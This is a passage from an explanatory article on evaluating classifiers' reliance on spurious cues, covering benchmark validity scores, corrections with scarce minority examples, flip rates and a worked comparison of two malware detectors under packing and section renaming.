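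*K* behaved as intended when Bell and colleagues altered Waterbirds. It rose when they strengthened the correlation between bird type and background or obscured the birds with noise, and fell when they obscured the backgrounds. Replacing reweighting with group DRO gave almost the same values (correlation 0.97), but *K* became less reliable when the background labels contained errors.

The two spreads in the table are standard deviations in percentage points. Convergent validity is how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in *K* grows, so higher values are better.

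| Benchmark | *K* | Spread between groups, ordinary training | Spread between methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds (birds on urban or rural backgrounds) | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
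| ColorMNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG (objects and backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG failed all three requirements, while MNLI and Animals vs. Plants failed only convergent validity. Bell and colleagues designed Animals vs. Plants so that its supposed cue, the continent where a picture was taken, would be practically useless to a model. The benchmark still met the other two requirements, so unequal groups and differences between methods are not enough to show that a benchmark tests spurious correlations.

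The verdicts also depend on judgement. Bell and colleagues give no cut-off for discriminative power, yet they pass a benchmark with a spread of 2.96 points and fail one with a spread of 2.16. The case against MNLI is even weaker. Bell and colleagues say that *K* cannot be compared between image networks and language models, and CivilComments was the only other language benchmark, so MNLI's *K* could be compared with only one other.

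*K* helps explain the disagreement between Waterbirds and NICO++, which has a *K* of −0.47. If something other than the spurious correlation makes NICO++ difficult, a method that removes the correlation may not help. Bell and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the method that did best on the benchmark whose *K* is closest to the new dataset's. This strategy gave the best or joint best result of three selection strategies on five of eight datasets. The support is weak because many of the gains were small. On MetaShift, the suggested method did 3.6 points worse than the method with the best average over all benchmarks.

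Later work has extended this approach but has not settled which benchmarks to trust. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both convergent validity and discriminant validity (the requirement that tests of different things give different results) to 56 AI benchmarks. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* points to another source of disagreement, reporting that a large comparison of methods for handling new data sources had traced most earlier gains to inconsistent testing. Bell and colleagues also left open how to evaluate methods without group labels. HullProbe is a partial answer because it doesn't need these labels, but someone still has to divide the object into meaningful parts.

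### Corrections with few minority examples

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender tested how well corrections work when minority examples are scarce. Most of their tests used 800 training and 200 validation images. In the "symmetric" version of each dataset, 98 percent of each class followed the correlation, which left eight training and two validation images in each minority group.

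They started with ordinarily trained networks and compared five corrections: DFR, group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD. P-ClArC removes the direction associated with the cue from a network's activations, while RR-ClArC trains the network to be less sensitive to that direction. CFKD generates altered images that change the network's prediction and has a teacher label them. If the correct class has not changed according to the teacher's label, CFKD adds the image to the training data.

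The table shows the average accuracy over the four groups when the methods that need group labels had the correct ones.

| Dataset and cue | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces, watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
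| Camelyon17, hospital | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Ovarian follicles, size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The follicle images had a natural correlation between size and stage of development, and more minority examples than the other datasets. CFKD did best on six of the nine dataset versions in the full study. But its teacher was a network trained on balanced data instead of a human expert, so CFKD had information that the other methods lacked.

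DFR did much worse here than in the HullProbe tests, probably because of the data available for retraining. For every dataset except the follicles, it had 32 images, all taken from the original training data. The networks usually classified these images perfectly already, so there was little error left to correct. DFR's low score here is therefore weak evidence about how it performs with enough held-out data.

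Delzer and Bender also tried to find the groups automatically with SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps in the hope that each cluster represents a different way of reaching a decision. It gave usable labels for only five of the nine dataset versions, and was consistently accurate only for Squares. Among the faces that weren't smiling, SpRAy put 30 images in the minority group, but only 20 percent of them belonged there. Even to get the usable results, the researchers generally had to draw the clusters by hand, which was easier because they knew the cue in advance.

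Some of these failures may have occurred because the method found an unintended shortcut instead of the planted one. On Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that appeared in only one class, and on the blond-hair data it grouped them by background colour.

The small validation groups also made choosing between versions of a model unreliable. In a group of two images, accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. If errors are independent, a model that is right half the time in both minority groups has a 1 in 16 chance of classifying all four minority validation images correctly, so a search over 100 such models would produce about six with perfect scores on those images.

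Delzer and Bender saw the effect of this with RR-ClArC. On the smiling faces, the version they selected using SpRAy's labels had an average group accuracy of 57.0 percent, compared with 68.7 percent for the version selected using the correct labels. Another of the 20 top-ranked versions would have done about as well as the latter, so the correction had worked, but they had not found that version using the validation score.

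### When two scores disagree

Two scores can differ widely without either being wrong. Suppose a test set has 1,000 malicious programs, and 900 of them contain a harmless compiler string. A detector catches 882 of the programs with the string (98 percent) and 60 of the 100 without it (60 percent), a gap of 38 percentage points. The evaluators then remove the string from the programs that have it, add it to those that don't, and confirm that the programs still work. The detector now misses only 9 of the 942 programs it originally caught, so the flip rate is about 1 percent.

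The group comparison correctly shows that the detector misses many of the malicious programs without the string, and the flip rate correctly shows that the missing string is not the reason. Perhaps most of those programs belong to a family that encrypts its code. In that case, removing the string would help attackers very little, and the developers should collect more examples of that family instead of trying to make the detector ignore the string.

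The scores can also disagree in the other direction. If every malicious program in the test set contained the string, there would be no group of malware without it. Accuracy on the worst remaining group could be 98 percent even if the detector would miss half of the malware with the string removed, and only the intervention would reveal this.

In the HullProbe tests, attribution barely changed even when the flip rate fell sharply. Integrated gradients placed 21 percent of the attribution on the hull after ordinary training and 20 percent after DFR, while the recolour flip rate fell from 39 to 12 percent. The hull's share under two other attribution methods also changed by no more than five points across the five training methods. The hull covered about 12 percent of the image, so integrated gradients gave it extra weight for its size, but this weight was almost useless for measuring how much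 reliance had changed.

Intervention scores therefore have the best support as measures of reliance, at least for cues that researchers can change cleanly. Shuffling and probes have given misleading results in tests where researchers knew the correct answer. Naive baselines and mutual information don't examine the model, so tests with planted shortcuts can't validate them as measures of its reliance.

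### Scores as training targets

A score becomes weaker evidence once developers train a model to improve it. The flip rate is easy to lower, since a detector that calls every program benign has a flip rate of zero. Penalizing classification errors during training as well rules out this solution but not subtler ones. For example, a detector trained on apps with random package names might learn to recognize the same libraries from their code.

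RR-ClArC makes a sensitivity score part of the training objective:

loss = classification loss + λ(∇*f* · *v*)²

Here *v* is the direction in the network's activations associated with the cue, ∇*f* · *v* is how quickly the output changes in that direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training directly reduces this sensitivity, so a low value afterwards is weak evidence that the correction worked. The researchers may have estimated *v* from as few as eight minority images, and the network could still use the cue through another direction. Even when the gradient is small, a large change in the activations could still affect the output. On Camelyon17, RR-ClArC raised average group accuracy by 26 points in the symmetric version but lowered it from 75.4 to 75.1 percent in a version where the cue was unevenly distributed in only one class.

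Training on an intervention can also shift reliance to another feature or leave it unchanged. Mohammad and Younis trained one network on ships with randomly replaced hulls, which is close to HullProbe's edit. The hull's share of the network's sensitivity did not fall. Training with replaced backgrounds raised that share by 0.069, perhaps because the network compensated by relying more on the ship's body.

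A score can still be useful for training without being an accurate measurement. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) scores training examples by how likely they are to encourage shortcuts, then reduces the influence of high-scoring examples and adjusts the updates they produce. The score had a correlation of 0.67 with the true shortcut rate, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. A method that discarded suspicious examples was slightly better at detecting shortcuts, with an F1 score of 0.69 compared with 0.64, but the model trained with the score was 17.8 percentage points more accurate than the model trained with that method.

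To check whether such training has reduced reliance, evaluators need a test that was not used in training or model selection. For RR-ClArC, they could change the cue in the input instead of measuring sensitivity along *v* again.

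## Evaluating a malware detector with several scores

An evaluator with access to a detector and its training data can combine most of the scores described so far. Starting with the easiest tests makes sense because they narrow down which cues to examine with more laborious ones, such as editing programs and checking that they still work. Researchers have tried most of the eight steps below on malware, but no published study seems to have applied all of them to one detector.

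| Step | Result | Tried on malware? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the detection threshold | Share of malware caught at a stated false-positive rate | Yes |
| 2. List suspected cues, with reasons | Cues to test | Yes, usually for a few types of cue |
| 3. Run a naive baseline | Accuracy from spurious features alone | Yes, on Android |
| 4. Cross each cue with the label | Accuracy in four groups | Partly: three of the four groups for packing |
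| 5. Hold out a source and a later period | Drop in performance | Yes |
| 6. Edit malicious and benign test files | Flip rate for each class | Partly: accuracy after packing both classes |
| 7. Shuffle related features together | Model reliance | Proposal: shuffling has mainly served to select or rank features |
| 8. Look for missed cues with attribution | New cues for step 2 | Yes |

### Setting the threshold

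Group accuracies, flip rates and false alarms all depend on the threshold. The evaluator should decide which false-positive rate users can tolerate, find the threshold that gives this rate on validation data, and use that threshold for every later test. Arp and colleagues warn that tuning thresholds on test data can give over-optimistic results. In *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, Alharbi and Syed (2026) also propose fixing the threshold on validation data, but they choose the threshold that catches 95 percent of malware, which doesn't limit the number of false alarms.

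The tolerable rate depends on how rare malware is. If a share π of programs are malware, and the detector catches a share *R* of them and wrongly flags a share *F* of benign programs, then

share of alarms that are correct = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*)

Tegegn and Rubin mention that less than 1 percent of 2.5 million apps in Google Play were found to be malicious. On average, the six detectors they tested on AndroZoo caught 73.9 percent of malware and wrongly flagged 8.9 percent of benign apps. If 1 percent of apps were malware, only about 8 percent of the alarms from a detector with those average rates would be correct. A detector that catches 90 percent of malware would need a false-positive rate of 0.9 percent for half of its alarms to be correct, and a rate of 0.1 percent for nine in ten to be correct.

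Measuring such a low false alarm rate takes many benign programs. Ten false alarms among 10,000 benign programs give a rate of 0.1 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.18 percent.

### Finding and screening cues

The evaluator should write down why each suspected cue might be spurious. For example, someone could change it without changing what the program does. The evaluator will find many cues by looking at the file formats and how the data was collected, and can find others by reading a random sample. When Arp and colleagues classified code snippets from a dataset of software vulnerabilities by hand, they noticed that certain buffer sizes seemed to occur in only one class.

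The package-name classifier already provides a naive baseline for Android. For Windows, a baseline could start with file size and entropy. Aghakhani and colleagues encrypted whole programs with their own packer, which hid almost everything else from static analysis. Their detector was still 72.67 percent accurate, partly because the benign files were larger. Without size and entropy, its accuracy fell to 56.85 percent, and to 50 percent when they also reselected the other features on balanced data.

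A simple statistical test can then show which cues to examine more closely. *UNMASK* uses a two-proportion test on texts where the cue and the label disagree. For a cue associated with malware, the equivalent is to compare the false-positive rates on benign programs with and without it:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of programs, and *p* is the rate for both groups combined. In the earlier invented example, detector A wrongly flags 20 percent of benign programs with the cue and 1 percent of those without it, while B flags 7 and 5 percent. With 50 programs in the first group and 450 in the second, *z* is about 7.6 for A and 0.6 for B. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level requires a *z* of 1.64, so only A's difference is significant. With ten times as many programs, B's difference would be significant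 too, so a cue whose effect is not significant in a small sample may still matter. An evaluator who screens many cues should require a higher *z*, or some will appear significant by chance.

### Testing groups, sources and edited files

Aghakhani and colleagues trained a detector on unpacked benign programs and packed malware. It wrongly flagged 2.64 percent of new unpacked benign programs but 23.40 percent of packed benign programs. They had no group of unpacked malware, because their experiments did not need one. Their tools labelled 5,752 malicious files as unpacked, but when they examined 20 of these by hand, 18 contained an unpacking routine. Evaluators should check a sample from each group by hand, since errors in labelling the cue, here packing, can easily distort a small group's score.

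The next step is to test the detector on data from a source and a period absent from training, as the sandbox study did. A drop in performance can have causes other than reliance on spurious features, so *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), a paper on detecting spoofing attacks, also calls for controlled interventions.

In 2018, *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* applied such an intervention to both classes by packing a balanced test set of about 80,000 files with UPX and scanning them again. The table shows the results for two learned models and two of the four commercial antivirus products tested. The n-gram model looks for short sequences of bytes.

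| Detector | Benign files wrongly flagged, before and after packing | Malware missed, before and after packing |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram model | 7.9% → 25.2% | 1.3% → 5.0% |
| MalConv | 9.3% → 31.9% | 2.8% → 7.8% |
| Antivirus product 1 | 5.7% → 3.0% | 0.5% → 39.2% |
| Antivirus product 4 | 6.2% → 6.6% | 8.1% → 4.8% |

After packing, average accuracy fell by about 14 points for MalConv and 18 for the first antivirus product. MalConv raised many more false alarms, while the antivirus product missed much more malware, probably because packing hid the patterns it searches for. MalConv also missed more malware, so it did not simply treat every packed file as malicious.

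These are net changes, in which flips in opposite directions cancel. To calculate a flip rate, the evaluator must compare the two verdicts on each file. The evaluator should also exclude files that the edit has broken. Aghakhani and colleagues found that 94.56 percent of packed programs showed the same behaviour as the originals. If the remaining 5 percent stayed in the test, they could account for all of a small flip rate.

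An evaluator can check that the test works by applying it to a detector known to rely on the cue. Aghakhani and colleagues made such detectors by packing the benign training files with four packers and the malware with five others. When they swapped the packers in the test files, accuracy was between 0.01 and 12.57 percent, depending on which packers were in each set. If packing and unpacking files hardly changed such a detector's verdicts, the test would be faulty.

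Attribution can suggest cues that the original list missed. Alharbi and Syed propose comparing the features with the highest attributions with documented malware behaviours. They translate these features into a set of behaviours, *M*, and compare it with a reference set for the same file, *T*:

consistency = 2|*M* ∩ *T*| / (|*M*| + |*T*|)

If the features suggest three behaviours, the reference lists four, and two appear in both, the score is 4/7, or 0.57. A file gets no score if none of its top features can be linked to a behaviour, so a detector that relied entirely on compiler traces in half of the files could still have a high average on the rest. Alharbi and Syed plan to report how many files the score covers. The files it leaves out may be the most useful for finding spurious cues.

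### Choosing between detectors A and B

Suppose the cue in the invented example is the set of section names that a popular packer leaves in a file. These names occur in 90 percent of the malware and 10 percent of the benign programs. An evaluator can rename the sections without changing what the program does, and can shuffle as a group the columns that describe the names. The results below are also invented, and the last three rows come from a test set that is half malware.

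| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate for malware when the cue is removed | 24% | 3% |
| Flip rate for benign programs when the cue is added | 17% | 2% |
| Original error | 3.9% | 6.8% |
| Error after shuffling the cue | 11.9% | 7.7% |
| Model reliance | 3.1 | 1.1 |

A catches 98 percent of malware with the cue and 70 percent of malware without it. When the cue is removed, A misses 24 percent of the malware it had caught, which lowers its detection rate by about 23.5 points if it still misses everything it missed before. The names therefore explain most of the 28-point gap. The rest could come from other effects of packing, or from malware families that are harder to recognize. B relies on the names much less.

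But the two detectors have different false-positive rates, 2.9 percent for A and 5.2 percent for B. Suppose raising B's threshold lowers its rate to 2.9 percent. B would then wrongly flag 3.8 percent of benign programs with the cue and 2.8 percent of those without it, and it would catch 86 percent of malware with the cue and 81 percent without it. The next table shows what would happen if each detector scanned 100,000 programs, 1,000 of them malware.

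| | A | B | B, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware caught | 952 | 916 | 855 |
| Malware caught if none of it has the cue | 700 | 880 | 810 |
| False alarms if 10% of benign programs have the cue | 2,871 | 5,148 | 2,871 |
| False alarms if 50% of benign programs have the cue | 10,395 | 5,940 | 3,267 |
| Correct alarms if 10% of benign programs have the cue | 24.9% | 15.1% | 22.9% |
| Correct alarms if 50% of benign programs have the cue | 8.4% | 13.4% | 20.7% |

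For example, if half of the benign programs have the cue, A's false-positive rate is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 1 = 10.5 percent, which gives 10,395 false alarms among 99,000 benign programs. The second row uses the detection rates for malware that already lacks the cue. If attackers only renamed the sections in malware that now has the cue, the flip rates suggest that A would catch about 740 of the 1,000 malicious programs and B about 890.

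In current conditions, A is better than B with the higher threshold, since it catches 97 more malicious programs with the same number of false alarms. A detects more malware as long as at least about 48 percent of malware has the cue. But section names are very easy to change, so a company that expects attackers to adapt should prefer B. B is also safer if legitimate developers start to use the packer. Half of all benign programs would be a high share for one packer, though Aghakhani and colleagues found that share for packers of all kinds combined.

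None of the three options would be good enough to delete files automatically, because at least three quarters of the alarms would be false even in current conditions. A company that wanted nine in ten alarms to be correct would have to raise both thresholds much further and repeat the comparison, and the ranking might change.

### What to report

Each score needs an interval and the number of programs behind it. If the evaluator edited 500 malicious programs that had the cue, A originally caught 490 of them and B caught 460. The 95 percent intervals for the flip rates would then be about 20 to 28 percent for A and 2 to 5 percent for B, so the difference between the detectors would be clear. A report should also give:

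- the threshold, the data used to set it and the share of malware in the test set
- every cue tested, including those that had no effect
- the controls for each edit, and how many edited programs no longer worked
- results for each app market, time period and source, where there are several
- the result of the naive baseline on the same data

An evaluation should report results separately for malware and benign programs, because a detector's score on malware might look acceptable even if it flags benign programs just as often. Aghakhani and colleagues submitted programs packed with the commercial packer PELock to VirusTotal. One of the machine-learning products on VirusTotal flagged 81.7 percent of the packed malware and 81.5 percent of the packed benign programs, so its verdict was almost no help in telling whether a program packed with PELock was malicious.

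### Whether to use a single number

A single score can help a buyer rank several detectors or a developer track changes between versions. Perasso and colleagues designed their byte-region score to help decide which of two detectors was more suitable for use. Using a single score also makes it harder to choose the most favorable one after seeing the results.

Any single summary score depends on how the evaluator weights cues and classes. The ranking from the byte-region score changes with the mix of malicious and benign files. Adding many harmless cues to the list lowers the average flip rate without improving the detector.

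The harm from errors is a better basis for a single number, provided that the assumptions are stated. If half of the benign programs had the cue, A would raise 7,128 more false alarms than B with the higher threshold and catch 97 more malicious programs. A would be the better choice only if missing one malicious program did more harm than about 73 false alarms. This comparison helps a user choose, but it doesn't measure reliance, and another user could reasonably reach a different answer. To measure reliance, reporting the highest flip rate for each class and naming the cue is more useful than averaging over cues.

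### Decisions that the scores can inform

The scores can help developers decide what data to collect. If a detector wrongly flags packed benign programs, adding more of them to the training data can help. Aghakhani and colleagues raised the share of packed files among the benign training examples, using an even mix of packers and keeping the training set the same size. The false-positive rate on packed files fell from 99.76 to 16.03 percent. But in a similar experiment with files as they occurred in the wild, the rate on unpacked files rose from 3.18 to 16.24 percent, because packed examples had replaced unpacked ones. It is therefore better to add examples than to replace them, and to test both groups again afterwards.

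Flip rates can also help developers choose between collecting more data and retraining the detector to ignore a cue. If the accuracy gap is large but the flip rate is low, as in the earlier compiler-string example, more data should help. If both are high, developers could train on edited copies of programs, with the cue added or removed. They would then need a different edit for the final test, as *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* warns.

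A developer deciding whether to release a detector should set limits before testing it. One limit could be a maximum false-positive rate for every group of more than a certain number of benign programs. A detector that exceeded this rate might still be useful for ranking files for analysts.

A detector with good scores may still rely on spurious features, because the scores cover only the cues on the list. If an edit flips the detector's verdict on none of 300 randomly chosen programs, the true flip rate for that edit is probably below 1 percent, but this result doesn't measure reliance on other cues.

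The scores also cannot show that a detector will resist a determined attacker. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* describes making up to ten random, harmless changes to each of 1,000 malicious files, such as renaming sections or adding unused imports. Only 20 of the files evaded MalConv, while 783 evaded one antivirus product. Yet most malware evaded MalConv when Demetrio and colleagues used an algorithm to choose a few bytes of the DOS header. An attacker needs only one version that works, so if each version had an independent 1 percent chance of evading detection, an attacker who tried 100 would succeed about 63 percent of the time. Arp and colleagues therefore recommend separate tests against an adversary who knows the detector and adapts to it.

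### What malware benchmarks report

Reliance scores do not yet seem to be standard in malware benchmarks. Perasso and colleagues hoped in 2025 that their method could lead to the first such benchmark. For Android, Chow and colleagues found no reliable standard benchmark of any kind. Of the datasets they surveyed, 95 percent violated at least three of their recommendations about things like dates and app markets.

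Newer benchmarks put more emphasis on change over time. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) covers 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015. Each app has static features, behaviour recorded in a sandbox and a graph of which functions call each other. The main results are F1 scores and AUCs for increasing gaps between training and testing. With static features, XGBoost, which combines decision trees, had an average F1 score of 91.5 percent without a time gap, 39.4 percent with a short one and 31.5 percent with a long one. Its AUC fell much less, from 98.2 percent without a gap to 84.6 percent with a short one and 85.3 percent with a long one. The model could still rank apps fairly well, so part of the fall in F1 may have come from an unsuitable threshold or a different share of malware. Neither score measures reliance, though the benchmark also includes analyses of feature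 importance and of missing types of data. An evaluator could calculate model reliance by shuffling one of the three types of data at a time.

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides features for 3.2 million files in six formats and reserves files from the last 12 of 64 weeks for testing. It also includes 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first. This "challenge" set tests detectors on evasive malware, but a detector could miss these files for many reasons besides relying on a spurious feature.

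EMBER2024 suits some of the steps above. Its features for Windows programs include separate groups for the DOS header, the Rich Header, digital signatures and errors in reading the file, so an evaluator could shuffle each group separately. Crossing packing with the label would be harder, because the packer tags come from antivirus detections and the benign files have none. Only about 6 percent of the malware files have a packer tag, far below the 75 percent that Aghakhani and colleagues found to be packed in their data, so the tags probably miss most packed files. Researchers would have to identify packing themselves in both classes. To edit the programs, they would also have to download them from VirusTotal, because the dataset does not include the original files.

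Researchers have measured how some commercial products respond to packing, but buyers may not be able to use the results. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* refers to its four antivirus products only by number, because their licences prohibit naming them in published comparisons.
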